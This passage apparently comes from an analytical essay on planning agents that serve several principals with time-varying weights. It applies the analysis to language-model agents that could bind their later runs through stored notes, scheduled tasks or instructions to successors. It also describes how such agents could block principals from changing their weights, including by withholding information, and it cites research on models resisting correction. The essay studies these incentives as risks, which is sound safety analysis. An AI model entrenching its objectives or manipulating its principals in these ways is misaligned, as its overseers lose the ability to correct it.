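A naive planner corresponds to the ignorant agent. It expects to work from the next period onward whether or not it changes its weights, so it values both options at 3.20 and sees no need to change them.

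### What a sophisticated planner would fix

Changing the weights in the pooled objective is the most flexible way for a planner to bind itself, because its later selves can still respond to new information. But a language-model agent normally can't edit its own network, and each new run may begin with the principals' original instructions. To bind its later runs, it would have to use something that lasts between them, such as stored notes, scheduled tasks or instructions to other agents.

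A stored plan binds a later self only if a program enforces it, because a later self with equal weights that reads "work from now on" would still rather play once more. That program may be unable to adapt when circumstances change. Instructions to a successor are less rigid. In the savings problem, for example, the planner could tell its successors to use the best delegate's weights, which favour the patient principal.

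An AI system has the strongest incentive to bind itself when foresight alone gains it nothing, as in the play-or-work and savings problems. It has almost no incentive to do so in the one-off task.

Even a sophisticated planner may put off committing itself. Suppose it can promise at any date to work forever, starting immediately. Promising now is worth 3.00, but playing once and promising next period is worth 3.20. Waiting two or three periods is also better than promising now, but waiting four is worse. If there is a last date for promising, the planner may therefore promise up to three periods late. If the promise instead took effect one period later, the planner would make it at once, because it could still play in the meantime.

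### Binding the principals too

A planner that has bound itself also has a reason to stop its principals from changing their minds. Suppose the planner in the play-or-work problem has reached the second date with weights of 0.5 and 0.9. By those weights, working forever is worth 2.70 and playing forever 0.50. The planner would lose 2.20 if its weights became equal again, whether through a fault in its program or a decision by its principals.

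Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent given the wrong utility function would resist its designers' attempts to correct it, and that an agent supposed to learn its goals gradually would want to stop learning. *Utility Engineering* found that larger language models were less favourable to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. These were answers to hypothetical questions, and the paper says they do not show that current models actively resist changes.

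Mistakes about patience could lead to large losses. Suppose the planner believes that the impatient principal's discount factor is 0.5, but it is really 0.9. Playing forever would then be worth 5.00, while the plan to play once and then work forever would be worth only 3.20. A planner that had committed to its weights would keep working even after the principals discovered the error.

One compromise is to store the running weights where the planner can read them but only the principals can change them. This leaves open which principals should be able to change them. The planner also still has an incentive to influence the principals' decision, for example by withholding information that might lead them to change the weights.
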